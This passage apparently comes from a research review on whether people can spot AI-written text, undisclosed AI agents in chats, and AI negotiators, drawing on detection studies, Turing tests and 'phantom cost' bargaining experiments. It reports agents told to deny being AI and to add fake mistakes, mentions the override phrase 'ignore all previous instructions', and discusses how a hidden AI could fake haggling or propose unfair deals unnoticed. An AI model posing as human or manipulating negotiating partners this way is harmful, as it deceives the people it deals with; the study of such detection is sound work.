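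A simpler explanation is that a few of the texts really were written by humans. Six of the 41 contained little or no wording from the chatbot, and one warned writer never used it. Judges chose that writer's two texts 76% and 72% of the time. Without them, the warned writers' share falls to 52.1% of 1,821 comparisons, and a result that far from 50% would come up by chance about 7% of the time. Even that 7% is too low, because it treats every comparison as independent when the same few texts appear repeatedly, a problem that Tabach acknowledges. The measures did capture this writer's distinctive features, which were many contractions, personal phrasing and sentences of varying length, but averaging hides such features when each group has so few writers.

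Some of the effect may still be real. Judges preferred 15 of the 23 texts by warned writers more often than not, compared with five of the 18 by unwarned writers. Warned writers also spent about two minutes longer on each text. If they used the time to make the text more their own, readers may have noticed. But 21 writers are too few to be sure, and most judges decided after only the first 150 words.

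### Why feedback and length matter

Results differ between studies partly because the studies ask the question in different forms. Judging an AI text next to a human one is easier than judging either alone, because the judge only has to decide which seems more artificial, not where to set a threshold. In signal detection theory, an unbiased judge is right with probability Φ(d′/2) on single texts and Φ(d′/√2) on pairs, where Φ is the inverse of z and converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion. A judge with a d′ of 1 would be right on 69% of single texts and 76% of pairs. Wang and colleagues mostly used pairs, and a judge who scores 87.6% on pairs would be expected to score about 79% on single texts.

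Milička and colleagues also used pairs, so the percentages overstate their readers' skill. Readers told the right answer after each pair averaged 65.1% correct (d′ of about 0.5), while those told only at the end averaged 55.4% (d′ of about 0.2). The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each pair for readers who got immediate feedback. The others did not improve over the session, and a few of them were repeatedly wrong, presumably because they kept applying a mistaken rule.

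Feedback also gave people a better idea of when to trust themselves. Without it, the most confident participants were right less than half the time. With feedback, high confidence went with high accuracy. Outside the laboratory, the people who feel certain are the most likely to accuse someone, but people almost never learn from ordinary correspondence whether they guessed right. People who write with AI do get something like feedback, since they know which text came from the AI. That may be how Russell and colleagues' experts learned without being taught.

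Annotated examples help people more than instructions on what to look for. Clark and colleagues tried written instructions, annotated examples and side-by-side comparisons, and according to Milička and colleagues only the examples made a significant difference. Practice alone probably does little. Kalashnikova and colleagues found a negligible learning effect. *Can Humans Tell?* reports improvement over the first 15 to 20 judgments, but its participants averaged only about two judgments each, so the few who got that far were probably unusually keen.

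A longer text gives readers more chances to find a cue. If 100 words give a reader a d′ of 0.3, and each further 100 words add equally good, independent evidence, sensitivity grows with the square root of length, to 0.6 at 400 words and 0.9 at 900. An unbiased reader would then be right 56% of the time at 100 words, 62% at 400 and 67% at 900. This fits the poor results on tweets and the good ones on whole articles, though those studies also differed in genre, language and readers. However, real cues are not independent, and extra length doesn't help readers who look for the wrong ones. In one study that Ramos reviewed, 20 experienced surgeons read manuscripts of about 2,500 words in their own specialty and were right 54% of the time.

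### Text that is partly AI

Everyday AI use often produces text that is part human and part AI, as when someone asks a chatbot to tidy a draft. In signal detection terms, the curve for edited texts lies somewhere between the human curve and the AI curve. If it lies halfway, d′ is half its value for fully AI-written text. An expert with a d′ of 3.3 would then be right about 80% of the time instead of 95%, and an ordinary reader with a d′ of 0.5 would be right 55% of the time instead of 60%.

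Results for software follow this pattern. The best general-purpose models that Desai and colleagues tested were right about 96% to 100% of the time when a person or an AI had written the whole text. They were right 77% to 81% of the time when an AI had written, rewritten or polished a text based on a person's ideas. Part of this drop comes from how AI text is defined. One of the test collections counts a text as AI prose after changes to as little as 2% of the words, and calling such a text human is hardly a mistake.

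There is little direct evidence about people. *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms of AI-generated content* compared five kinds of text. Judges correctly classified 17% of the human texts, 23% of those an AI lightly edited, 30% of those it heavily edited, 17% of those it wrote from bullet points and 10% of those it wrote from scratch. These differences could easily be due to chance. Judges could also answer "mixture", and did so for 12 of the 30 human texts and 17 of the 30 entirely AI texts. Someone who often answers "mixture" will tend to do better on mixed texts without being any better at detecting AI.

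### How software compares

Automated detectors now do far better than most people. Kalashnikova and colleagues ran two detectors on the texts that people had judged with 59% accuracy, and the detectors reached 88%. The best commercial products do better still. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19. All three missed 1% or less of AI text written from a simple prompt, but they missed more when the AI was imitating a particular author. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) found that detectors also do slightly worse on short passages, and that free, open-source detectors are much worse than commercial ones.

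Specialised detectors may no longer be necessary. Desai and colleagues simply asked 72 general-purpose models to judge who had written a text. On prose, GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, about as often as an untrained person. GPT-5.2, from 2025, was right 75% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from late 2026, 94%. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta was ridiculed for asking Claude whether AI had written a prize-winning story. Desai and colleagues say that this method became viable only a few months later.

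The rate of false accusations depends heavily on the detector. Desai and colleagues, one of whom works for Pangram's maker, found that the latest version of Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human texts in English. That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.03%, or 30 false accusations per 100,000 honest essays. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 19 of 495 texts, which would mean about 3,800 per 100,000. However, most of those errors were on fiction, and an earlier comparison described by Chicago Booth put the false alarm rates of all three products below 1%. Its researchers suggest that an institution first decide how many false accusations it will tolerate, for instance no more than 0.5% of human writing, and then choose the detector that catches the most AI text within that limit. Pangram's near-zero rate may not hold for everyone's writing, because Desai and colleagues excluded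 texts in other languages, some of which they suspected had been machine-translated.

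## Can people spot an AI taking part in a live conversation?

An AI ought to be easier to spot in a live chat than in a finished text, because people can ask for an explanation, change the subject and see how fast the answers come. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, tested this by placing undisclosed AI agents in group chats. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and put them in groups of three under the names Kevin, Stuart and Bob. Some groups were all human, some included one AI, and some consisted of two AIs and a single person.

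Each group had ten minutes to discuss one of three tasks: ranking items from a plane crash by their value for survival, deciding whom a self-driving car should save, or inventing a film plot. Yan and colleagues told participants they would work with other participants and did not mention AI. After the chat, they asked whether each teammate was human or AI, with "not sure" as a third option. This is prompted detection, but participants got the question too late to test their teammates.

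The 786 participants, in 471 groups, made 1,572 judgments. They called 217 of the 685 AI teammates AI, a hit rate of 0.317. They also called 245 of the 887 human teammates AI, a false alarm rate of 0.276. That gives

d′ = z(0.317) − z(0.276) ≈ −0.48 − (−0.60) = 0.12

Both values of z are negative because participants called fewer than half of either kind "AI". Yan and colleagues report 0.117 after a small correction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. Even at the top of that range, an unbiased judge would be right only 55% of the time. The calculation counts "not sure" as not saying "AI", but leaving those answers out hardly changes the result.

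Having one AI and one human to compare did not help people spot the AI. In groups with a single AI, d′ (where 0 is chance) was 0.02 when the AI was argumentative and −0.07 when it was supportive. The overall hit rate was higher than the rate in these groups, so people who were alone with two AIs must have done better. Subtracting the single-AI groups from the total implies that they flagged roughly 36% of their teammates, while people in all-human groups flagged about 27%. This may be because a chat feels slightly odd when AIs write most of the messages.

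The film task could have made people think of AI, because its plot had to center on an artificial general intelligence. Sensitivity was highest in this task, at 0.22, but the margin of error is too wide to say the topic made a difference.

Knowing more about AI did not detectably help either. The correlation between AI literacy and a participant's d′ was 0.075, with a confidence interval that included zero. Each participant judged only two teammates, which is too few to tell a skilled judge from a lucky one. The individual scores therefore cannot support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that everyone was about equally bad. The study could have missed a small minority who were as good as Russell and colleagues' expert readers.

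### Cues that people misread

The conversations contained plenty of evidence about which teammates were AI. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on ten features of each teammate's messages, such as tone, vocabulary and reply speed, and tested it on groups left out of its training. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen AI gets a higher "AI" score than a randomly chosen human. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The model reached 0.983, equivalent to a d′ of about 3.0, while the participants' d′ of 0.117 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53.

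In 149 three-member groups with exactly one AI, the model gave the AI the highest score 95.3% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Without timing information, it did so 96.6% of the time.

The comparison favours the model, which was trained on labelled conversations with the same kinds of agent, whereas people saw one conversation and never learned the answer. The result shows that the messages contained evidence of an AI, but not that an attentive person could have found it in ten minutes.

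Yan and colleagues also compared the features that led participants to say "AI" with those that actually distinguished the AIs. The table converts their estimates into the change in odds when one feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same.

| Feature of a teammate's messages | Odds that participants said "AI" | Odds that the teammate was an AI, in groups with one AI |
|---|---|---|
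| More conversational | × 0.79 | × 10.8 |
| Slower replies | × 0.81 | No clear effect |
| More positive tone | No clear effect | × 3.1 |
| More varied vocabulary | No clear effect | × 1.5 |
| More function words, such as "the" and "of" | No clear effect | × 0.25 |

The AIs were much more conversational than the people, but participants took a less conversational style as a sign of AI. They also took quick replies as a sign of AI, though reply speed was not a reliable sign in these groups.

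The agents' instructions probably explain both results. The agents were told to use casual language in at least 90% of messages, make small mistakes in about 30%, and avoid em dashes. They seem to have overdone the casualness. If anyone asked whether they were AI, they had to deflect with something like "lol, nope, just me here". Their timing was also deliberately irregular. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted half the time, averaging roughly one message every 50 seconds.

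The participants' written explanations contain the same mistakes. "Fast" was the most distinctive word both when they correctly identified an AI and when they mistook a human for one. "Repeating" was typical of false accusations, and "script" was too, though the evidence for it is weaker. "Slang" was typical of explanations from people who had mistaken an AI for a human, although informal language was the best sign of an AI in this experiment.

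Still, all ten features together barely predicted whether a participant would say "AI". The answers followed participants' overall impression of a teammate, measured by ratings of humanness and trust, more closely than anything in the messages. AIs averaged 5.10 out of 7 for humanness and humans 5.40, a gap of about 0.2 standard deviations, which is too small to have helped much in judging any one teammate.

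### Agreeable agents

Easy agreement did not seem to give AI away, and if anything, friction made people more suspicious. In groups with one AI, participants flagged 27% of the supportive agents and 28% of the contrarian ones, which challenged suggestions and sometimes wrote "whatever". *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), which describes GPT-5 agents with the same timing rules, reports hit rates of 25.5% for supportive agents and 31.6% for contrarian ones.

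Participants trusted supportive agents more than contrarian ones, with average trust ratings of 5.57 and 4.87 out of 7. Human teammates averaged 5.47, so people trusted a supportive AI about as much as they trusted each other.

The agents also changed how the groups worked. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed the same pool of 905 recruits, from sessions in August and September 2025. Contrarian agents lowered the quality of discussion and made people feel less safe speaking up. Supportive agents improved the discussion but did not affect how safe people felt. These effects remained after the researchers accounted for how well participants could detect the AIs.

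### Cicero's opponents

The group-chat experiment did not record whether anyone thought of AI before the question came up, but an older case gives some evidence on this. In 2022, Meta entered a program called Cicero in an anonymous online league for Diplomacy, a strategy game in which seven players negotiate alliances and often break them. According to Meta, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and sent an average of 130 messages per game, about 22 to each opponent. It scored more than twice its opponents' average and ranked in the top 10% of players with more than one game.

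The games took 72 hours in total, a little under two hours each. Gizmodo reports that the researchers saw no in-game messages suggesting that players thought they were facing an AI, but some players may have suspected it and kept quiet or raised it elsewhere. The league also ended in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, when people had much less reason to think a program could negotiate in fluent English. Still, these players had a strong interest in working out whom they could trust, and far longer to do it than people in most experiments.

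### When people know that an AI is present

Yan and colleagues note that a warning might have made participants more alert. Turing tests include such a warning. Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a way of asking whether machines can think, and researchers now also use it to measure whether people can recognise a machine. In the three-party version, an interrogator chats by text with a human and an AI at the same time, knowing that one of them is an AI, then has to pick the human.

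In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran 1,023 such games with 126 students and 158 Prolific workers. The games lasted up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages. In a later experiment, 205 Prolific workers played 396 games of 15 minutes, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. Some AIs received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

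| AI | Persona | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1 | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

A result of 50% means that interrogators could not tell the AI from the human. They judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, so they must have noticed a difference but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. By the formula for pairs, their d′ was about −0.9. Jones and Bergen suggest that the AI matched people's idea of a human better than most actual humans did.

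Extra time may have helped interrogators a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's success rate was 65% at five minutes and 56% at 15, a drop that could be due to chance. LLaMa's overall five-minute rate was also 56%, but it included students, who were harder to fool. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 can't show the effect of extra time, because both the model and the length changed. After 15 minutes with both witnesses, interrogators still chose GPT-5 over the real human more than half the time.

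The persona made the AI convincing by making it less polished. In *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, an article from UC San Diego, Bergen explains that the models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make. An AI that hasn't been told to be less polished is easier to recognise, but whoever hides an AI in a conversation can give it that instruction.

Students may have done better because they shared a campus with the human witness and could ask about it. Knowledge of language models and frequent chatbot use made no consistent difference to accuracy. In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), however, people who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were more accurate. Perhaps the faults that informed people knew to look for in 2023 have since disappeared. Interrogators in that study took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with the best-performing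 prompt, and recognised real humans in only 66%.

### What to ask

Interrogators in the 2026 study made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They asked directly whether the witness was human in 19% and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%.

Interrogators were most accurate when they did something strange, such as typing nonsense, or tried to override an AI's instructions with a standard phrase like "ignore all previous instructions". Few people did either, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether these tactics helped or whether better interrogators happened to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Mentions of family life were similarly a poor guide in written profiles.

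The best reasons for a verdict were what the witness did not know and how the witness handled questions, such as always asking one back. Not knowing something was a good sign that the witness was human. The most common reasons were style, in 27% of games, and the flow of the conversation, in 23%. One interrogator explained a choice by saying that "the conversation went smoother".

These findings are hard to use outside a test. Someone would have to suspect a new colleague of being an AI before thinking to type nonsense at them, and would look odd if the suspicion were wrong. Asking outright is more polite, but an AI given the instructions that Yan and colleagues used will deny being an AI.

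Software can look for evidence of AI without alerting anyone. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's five-minute games. For each pair, the detector had to pick the conversation between two humans. The original interrogators had been right in about 55% of these pairs, compared with about 89% for GPTZero, 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. Unlike Yan and colleagues' model, these systems received no labelled examples from the experiment, although they may have seen other text by the same AIs in training.

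The AI was harder for both general-purpose models and people to spot when it had a persona. Claude's accuracy fell from 96% to 59% and the interrogators' from 69% to 40%, while GPTZero's stayed about the same. But GPTZero had trouble with ELIZA, which Claude recognised every time, and its overall accuracy fell to 77% when it judged conversations one at a time. This task is more realistic because people rarely have a matching human conversation for comparison. Longer conversations were not consistently easier for any of the judges.

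### Weaker agents, voices and friends

People do better when the AI is less well disguised. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026), 17 people joined three-minute chats in rooms of four, knowing that some of the others might be AIs. The AIs ran on fairly small, freely available models. The humans' messages were about five words long on average, and the AIs' were more than three times as long, with about half as many spelling mistakes. The AIs also posted about 3.5 times as often.

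Di Maio and colleagues report 72% accuracy, counting an answer as correct only if it named all the humans and nobody else. They say guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. That baseline may be too low, because most participants in a typical room seem to have been AIs, and someone who named nobody would be right whenever the other three were all AIs. The human participants found 66% of the humans, but half of those they named as human were AIs. They clearly had some ability to tell humans from AIs, but 17 people are too few to say how much.

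People detect AI more often in speech than in text. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 397 people listened to short recorded dialogues and judged whether one of the speakers was a machine. The nine voice systems passed as human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers in English and 70% in Chinese.

Smoothness was a useful cue here. The systems spoke coherently and retained what the other speaker had told them, but their rhythm was too regular, and they left out the "ums", hedges and breaths of ordinary speech. Listeners with the most experience of AI were right 79% of the time, compared with 64% for those with the least. These results may not hold for live calls with newer systems, because listeners judged recordings of 20 to 60 seconds, could not ask questions, and heard systems from 2025 or earlier.

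All of these experiments used strangers, while the younger brother in the earlier example has known his brother all his life. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built an AI to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of that author's private messages. Twenty friends and colleagues then chatted with the author and the AI together for up to ten minutes and had to say which was which. They chose correctly in 13 of 20 rounds. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 82%, so the result is consistent with both guessing and a real ability to recognise the author.

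The AI imitated the author fairly well. When it competed with a friend who was also imitating the author, people took the AI for the author in 7 of 10 rounds, though ten rounds are weak evidence. Wellyanto and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which an AI's imitations worked much better on strangers than on acquaintances.

Players had to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and could not ask unrelated personal questions, which removed the most obvious advantage of knowing someone. The younger brother, by contrast, could ask about something that only the two of them remember. That might expose an AI answering without help, but it would not reveal the AI if his brother supplied the memory and the AI wrote the reply.

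## Does an unusually easy or generous deal make people suspicious, and of what?

A deal can seem odd because of its terms alone, however natural the conversation around it. Suppose two brothers are dividing the money from the sale of their father's house, and only the elder knows the price. He says it sold for 200,000 and offers the younger 120,000. The younger may wonder why he is getting the larger share, and whether the house really sold for more. If the price was 300,000, the elder would keep 180,000.

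*Too good to be true* (Steinel, van Beest and van Dijk, 2014) reports three experiments on bargaining between people. Participants faced opponents who had private information about the total amount to be divided. They became suspicious of offers that favoured them, but not of low or equal offers. This suspicion led them to reject the favourable offers more often than the equal ones.

Equal offers probably aroused no suspicion because the reason for them is obvious. Most people regard an even split as fair, and it is a very common offer in bargaining experiments. A low offer is unwelcome, but greed explains it. An offer that favours the recipient has no such obvious explanation, so the recipient starts to wonder what the opponent is hiding.

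Yet an equal offer can hide just as much. If the elder brother reports a price of 200,000 and proposes 100,000 each, the younger will probably think the offer is fair. But if the house actually sold for 300,000, he is worse off than with the offer that made him suspicious.

### Phantom costs

The same thing happens outside formal bargaining. *People Reject Free Money and Cheap Deals Because They Infer Phantom Costs* (Vonasch, Mofradidoost and Gray, 2024) reports ten experiments with 4,205 people in the United States and Iran. A phantom cost is a hidden drawback, real or not, that someone infers to explain an offer that seems too generous.

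In the first experiment, a student with a box of chocolate-chip cookies approached 200 people sitting alone on a university campus. He said the cookies were left over and offered each person either a free cookie or $2 to eat one. Among the 182 people in the analysis, 39.4% of those offered a free cookie ate it, but only 20.5% of those offered $2 did. Many said they thought something was wrong with the cookies.

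In fact, nothing was wrong with them, and the offer was part of a psychology study. Vonasch and colleagues excluded the four people who believed this from the analysis. Others may have suspected it without saying so, but most people who explained a refusal seem to have sensed something odd and guessed the wrong cause.

The other nine experiments used imaginary situations. In five of them, the researchers recorded what people commonly thought lay behind the offer.

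| Offer | What people commonly imagined |
|---|---|
| $100 to eat a spare ice cream sandwich | The ice cream was dirty, poisoned or drugged |
| $100 to let a stranger into an apartment building | Robbery or violence |
| $100 to accept a ride home from the airport | Kidnapping or human trafficking |
| Up to $960 an hour for construction work | A scam, illegal or dangerous work, or a typo in the advert |
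| $20 to walk down a path in a park | A trap, or something to hide on the other path |

Almost all of these are threats from other people. Even without the $100, 46% of participants mentioned some risk in a stranger's ice cream, and the money raised this to 71%.

Phantom costs do not always outweigh the money. Vonasch and colleagues describe the appeal of an offer as a difference:

V(w) = M(w) − C(w)

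Here w is the wage on offer, M is how attractive the money is, C is the phantom cost and V is the net psychological value. If an extra dollar makes someone imagine two dollars' worth of new drawbacks, V falls by one dollar. As wages rise, each extra dollar adds less to M, while C starts to climb once the wage passes the usual level. V therefore rises, peaks at the wage where one more dollar adds as much to C as to M, and then falls.

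The construction experiment fits this pattern. The usual wage was $15 an hour, and participants rated their willingness to take the job from −10 to 10. Willingness rose by 0.42 points per dollar between $5 and $35, then fell slowly, by 0.005 points per dollar (about one point per $200), up to $960. It averaged 0.58 at $960, compared with 4.09 at the usual wage. In Iran, willingness to take a cleaning job peaked at twice the usual wage. At 20 times the usual wage, it was still 4.50 on a seven-point scale, above the midpoint.

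Young (2024) points out in *Overly good deals put us off* that most of this research relied on what people said they would do, and that some of the offers were extreme. The cookie experiment is especially valuable because people had a real cookie in front of them.

### When generosity has an explanation

According to Vonasch and colleagues, people perceive phantom costs when they expect the other side to look after its own interests, see that it hasn't, and can't think of another reason why. Giving a reason, even an unattractive one, should therefore reduce the suspicion.

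They tested this with an imaginary flight in Indonesia, where two other airlines charged $235 and $275. On the same scale from −10 to 10, willingness to take the cheapest flight averaged 5.26 when it cost $205 and −1.07 when it cost $15. When a guidebook explained that the $15 flight had small, uncomfortable seats, willingness rose to 1.44, because people preferred a known discomfort to the dangers they would otherwise imagine.

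In Vonasch and colleagues' experiments, an explanation reduced phantom costs but did not eliminate them, although they conclude that it can. People still thought the $15 flight was riskier than the $205 one when uncomfortable seats explained the low fare. In the park experiment, the woman offering $20 explained that she would win a game show if people took her path. That made participants more willing to take it, but still less willing than if she had offered no money.

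The explanation also has to suit whoever gives it. In *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026), 292 people imagined a human or a robot offering cookies left over from a meal with friends. They rated the story's plausibility at 5.45 out of 7 for the human and 2.75 for the robot. People who found it more plausible suspected fewer bad intentions and were more willing to eat the cookie. An AI that passes for a person could use a human excuse without this loss of plausibility.

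Some generous offers make people less careful. The Association for Psychological Science's *Tempted by a Generous First Offer* describes an experiment in which people imagined selling a bicycle on Craigslist. Those who received a high first offer rated the buyer as more trustworthy and were far more likely to reveal a hairline fracture in the frame, accept a check and allow a test ride without a deposit.

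The difference may come from who has the hidden information. Steinel and colleagues' participants faced an opponent who knew more than they did about the money. The bicycle's seller knows more about the bicycle than the buyer does, so a high offer probably doesn't mean the buyer has spotted something the seller missed. The buyer may be keen or may not know what bicycles cost, and Vonasch and colleagues list not knowing an item's value as one possible explanation for a generous offer.

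People also differ in how much explanation they need for a generous offer. When a construction job paid $22 an hour instead of $15, distrustful participants imagined clearly more drawbacks, but the increase among trusting participants was small enough to be due to chance.

### Suspicious buyers who still buy

*People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, 2025) asked 855 Americans to imagine buying a used car worth about $30,000. A human or robot salesperson offered it for either $29,900 or $5,000. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated how much they suspected that the car had a problem or that the salesperson or the dealership's manager had a hidden agenda.

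The table gives the rise in suspicion, on a seven-point scale, when the price was $5,000 instead of $29,900.

| Target of suspicion | Human seller | Robot seller |
|---|---|---|
| The car | +1.53 | +0.88 |
| The seller | +1.34 | +0.56 |
| The manager | +1.10 | +0.51 |

Despite these suspicions, the odds of buying were 2.8 times higher at $5,000 than at $29,900 when the seller was human, and 7.5 times higher when the seller was a robot. A refusal rate can therefore badly understate how many people noticed something odd. Participants were not spending their own money, which may have made them bolder. The stakes may also explain why a very low price attracted car buyers but put off air passengers, since a car buyer risked losing $5,000 and a passenger risked dying.

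### Regret after instant acceptance

A deal can also be too easy without being generous. *Relief versus Regret* (Kray and Gelfand, 2009) describes a 2002 experiment by Galinsky and colleagues in which a shop owner asks a customer to make an offer for an Oriental rug. The owner either accepts at once or agrees after they exchange several offers. The final price is the same, but people were much less satisfied when the owner accepted at once.

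Galinsky and colleagues attributed this to counterfactual thinking, or imagining how events might have gone otherwise. When a seller immediately accepts a customer's first offer, the customer thinks a lower one might have succeeded too. People who thought of more ways they could have done better spent longer preparing for their next negotiation. Nothing in the studies suggests that they wondered who or what had accepted their offer.

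Not everyone regrets an easy deal. Kray and Gelfand had 34 students imagine agreeing to a salary of $50,000, either when the employer accepted their first request or after 20 minutes of haggling down from $54,000. Women reported more relief after the instant acceptance (5.33 out of 7, against 4.00). Men reported less (4.22, against 5.29), though this difference could easily be chance. Each group had only about eight or nine students, so the sizes of these effects are very uncertain. In a later experiment, men and women reacted similarly when the norms for negotiating were clear.

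Suppose a client offers the freelance designer from the earlier example 2,000 for a logo, and her program accepts within a second. The client may think that 1,500 would have been enough. He could well be right and still have no idea that he was bargaining with a program. The speed might make him think of AI, since people in Yan and colleagues' group chats took quick replies as a sign of it, but they had been asked about AI.

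### From surprise to motive

These reactions begin when an outcome breaks an expectation, which can happen without another person involved. The study *Too Good To Be True* found that people took longer to evaluate gambles that didn't fit the usual relation between risk and reward. The delay was greatest when an unusual gamble was also unusually good, and people's pupils widened too.

When another person is responsible for an unexpectedly easy or generous deal, people look for a motive. What they suspect depends on how the deal differed from what they expected. If an opponent offers too much from a sum of unknown size, greed is a natural explanation, because the opponent may be keeping even more. A very low price suggests a defect, and being paid to accept a favour suggests a trap. An instant yes suggests that the other side would have settled for less, so people suspect they missed a better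 deal.

In each case, people imagine that the other side knows something they don't, such as the true total, what happened to the cookies, or the lowest price the shop owner would take. The other side may also know about the use of AI when they don't, but AI use doesn't explain the terms in the same way. A program that sells a car for $5,000 is selling it for somebody, so the buyer would still want to know why the dealership allowed that price. In the car experiment, suspicion of the human manager rose even when a robot made the offer.

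AI would be a better explanation for an easy deal if people expected it to bargain weakly. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) suggests that if people learn to recognise language models that concede easily, they may in future bargain more aggressively against them, but it did not find people doing so.

### Does a suspicious deal make anyone think of AI?

No study appears to have shown that an unusually easy or generous deal leads people to infer a hidden AI. Hidden AI is not among the common explanations that Vonasch and colleagues recorded. The closest is a typo in the job advert, which at least explains the offer as an error rather than a plot. This absence is only weak evidence about people today, because the paper appeared in April 2024 and its Iranian experiment took place in 2020, when few people would have thought that an AI might have written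 a job advert.

The most relevant experiment is in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs* (Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch, 2026), where 664 people imagined a man or one of five robots pointing out a free parking spot. In half the cases, the man or robot also offered them $10 to park there. Participants explained the offer in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers by whether they referred to a mental state (intentions, desires or beliefs) or a mechanism (such as programming or a malfunction).

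Of the roughly 110 people who saw the man, only two gave a mechanical explanation, both after he had offered the $10. Even they may not have been thinking of a machine, because the researchers also counted "doing its job" as mechanical. However, participants had little reason to suspect AI, since they saw a photograph of the man and read that he called out to them as they drove along the street. People would have much more reason to suspect AI if they received a message from a seller they couldn't see.

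When a robot made the offer, the extra $10 made people more likely to explain it in terms of intentions and desires. Roughly a fifth of those who saw a robot said, when asked, that they had imagined a person controlling it remotely. The $10 increased that share more for Nao, a small humanoid robot, than for two robots that looked less human. This is some evidence that a strange offer from a machine makes people imagine a human controlling it, but there is none yet that people imagine a machine is involved when the offer comes from a person.

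People may be less suspicious of a generous offer when they know it comes from an AI. Vonasch and colleagues predicted this because people may not see an AI as having interests of its own. But Vonasch also told Scientific American, for *Phantom Costs Explain Why Some Deals Seem 'Too Good to Be True'*, that people tend to treat AI agents as if they had minds, which would weaken the effect. The car experiment gives some support to both ideas. Participants rated the robot's self-interest at 2.77 out of 7 and the human's at 5.28. When the discount was large, they suspected the robot less than the human, but they still suspected it.

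An earlier experiment with cookies, *Too good to be true* (Lebrun, Vonasch and Bartneck, 2024), had similar results. Offering $2 made people less likely to accept a cookie from either a human or a robot, though they accepted the robot's offers more often. Not all of the group's later studies with robots found this drop in acceptance. If people are more lenient towards machines, a seller who hides an AI behind a human name may make its most generous offers look worse than they would if buyers knew they came from an AI.

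### Why an even-handed mediator raises no alarm

When a mediator proposes moderate terms, little about the deal needs explaining. If a buyer opens at 4,000, a seller asks for 6,000, and a program acting under a human name suggests 5,000, both sides can see that the figure is the midpoint, and neither has given ground for no reason. Each has also made a concession, so neither is likely to think the other would have accepted its opening offer.

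The mediator could use the same program to produce a deal at 4,000 in one second or at 5,000 after an hour of messages, and only the first would be likely to cause regret. Friction is also easy to imitate. In Kray and Gelfand's scenario, the haggling was a few rising and falling numbers over 20 minutes, which any program could generate on the way to a figure set in advance.

Terms can differ moderately from the average and still escape notice. In the wage experiments, people found the usual pay neither exciting nor worrying. Slightly higher pay made them imagine some drawbacks, but they remained keen on jobs paying up to about double the usual amount. A program could therefore make noticeably more generous offers than most human negotiators before those offers became less attractive. It could also propose an unfair deal without arousing suspicion, such as an equal split based on a falsely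 reported house price.

Generous terms may not raise suspicion among friends and relatives. Vonasch and colleagues expect phantom costs mainly in dealings where people look after themselves, and much less in close relationships, where generosity is normal. What counts as normal also depends on the person. If the elder brother has never conceded anything, an even split might surprise the younger one more than an unfair offer would. The younger brother would then look for a reason, and guilt, a persuasive wife or a lawyer's letter would all explain the change.

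## Do people notice when AI negotiates or settles disputes?

The offers in those experiments came from people, real or imaginary, or from visibly robotic robots. To test whether terms alone reveal a hidden AI, researchers have to show people decisions that an AI made. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) did this in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, a study of 3,552 people. In the study, 2,905 people played five two-player games for money, in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the players, who still kept the winnings. The other 647 tried to identify ChatGPT's decisions.

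The games are standard ones in economics, with payoffs in units that the researchers converted into pounds:

- Ultimatum game: one player offers the other a share of 10 units, and the other sets the lowest offer they will accept. If the offer falls short, neither gets anything.
- Trust game: a sender with 5 units can pass on 2 of them, which the researchers triple. The receiver then decides how many of the 6 to give back.
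- Prisoner's dilemma: if both players cooperate, each gets 5, and if neither does, each gets 3. If only one cooperates, that player gets 1 and the other gets 8.
- Stag hunt: if both cooperate, each gets 8, and if neither does, each gets 4. A lone cooperator gets 1 and the other player gets 5.
- Coordination game: each player names one of five planets. They get 5 each if they name the same one and 2 each if they don't.

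The ultimatum and trust games have two roles each, so there were seven decisions in all.

### Picking out ChatGPT's decisions

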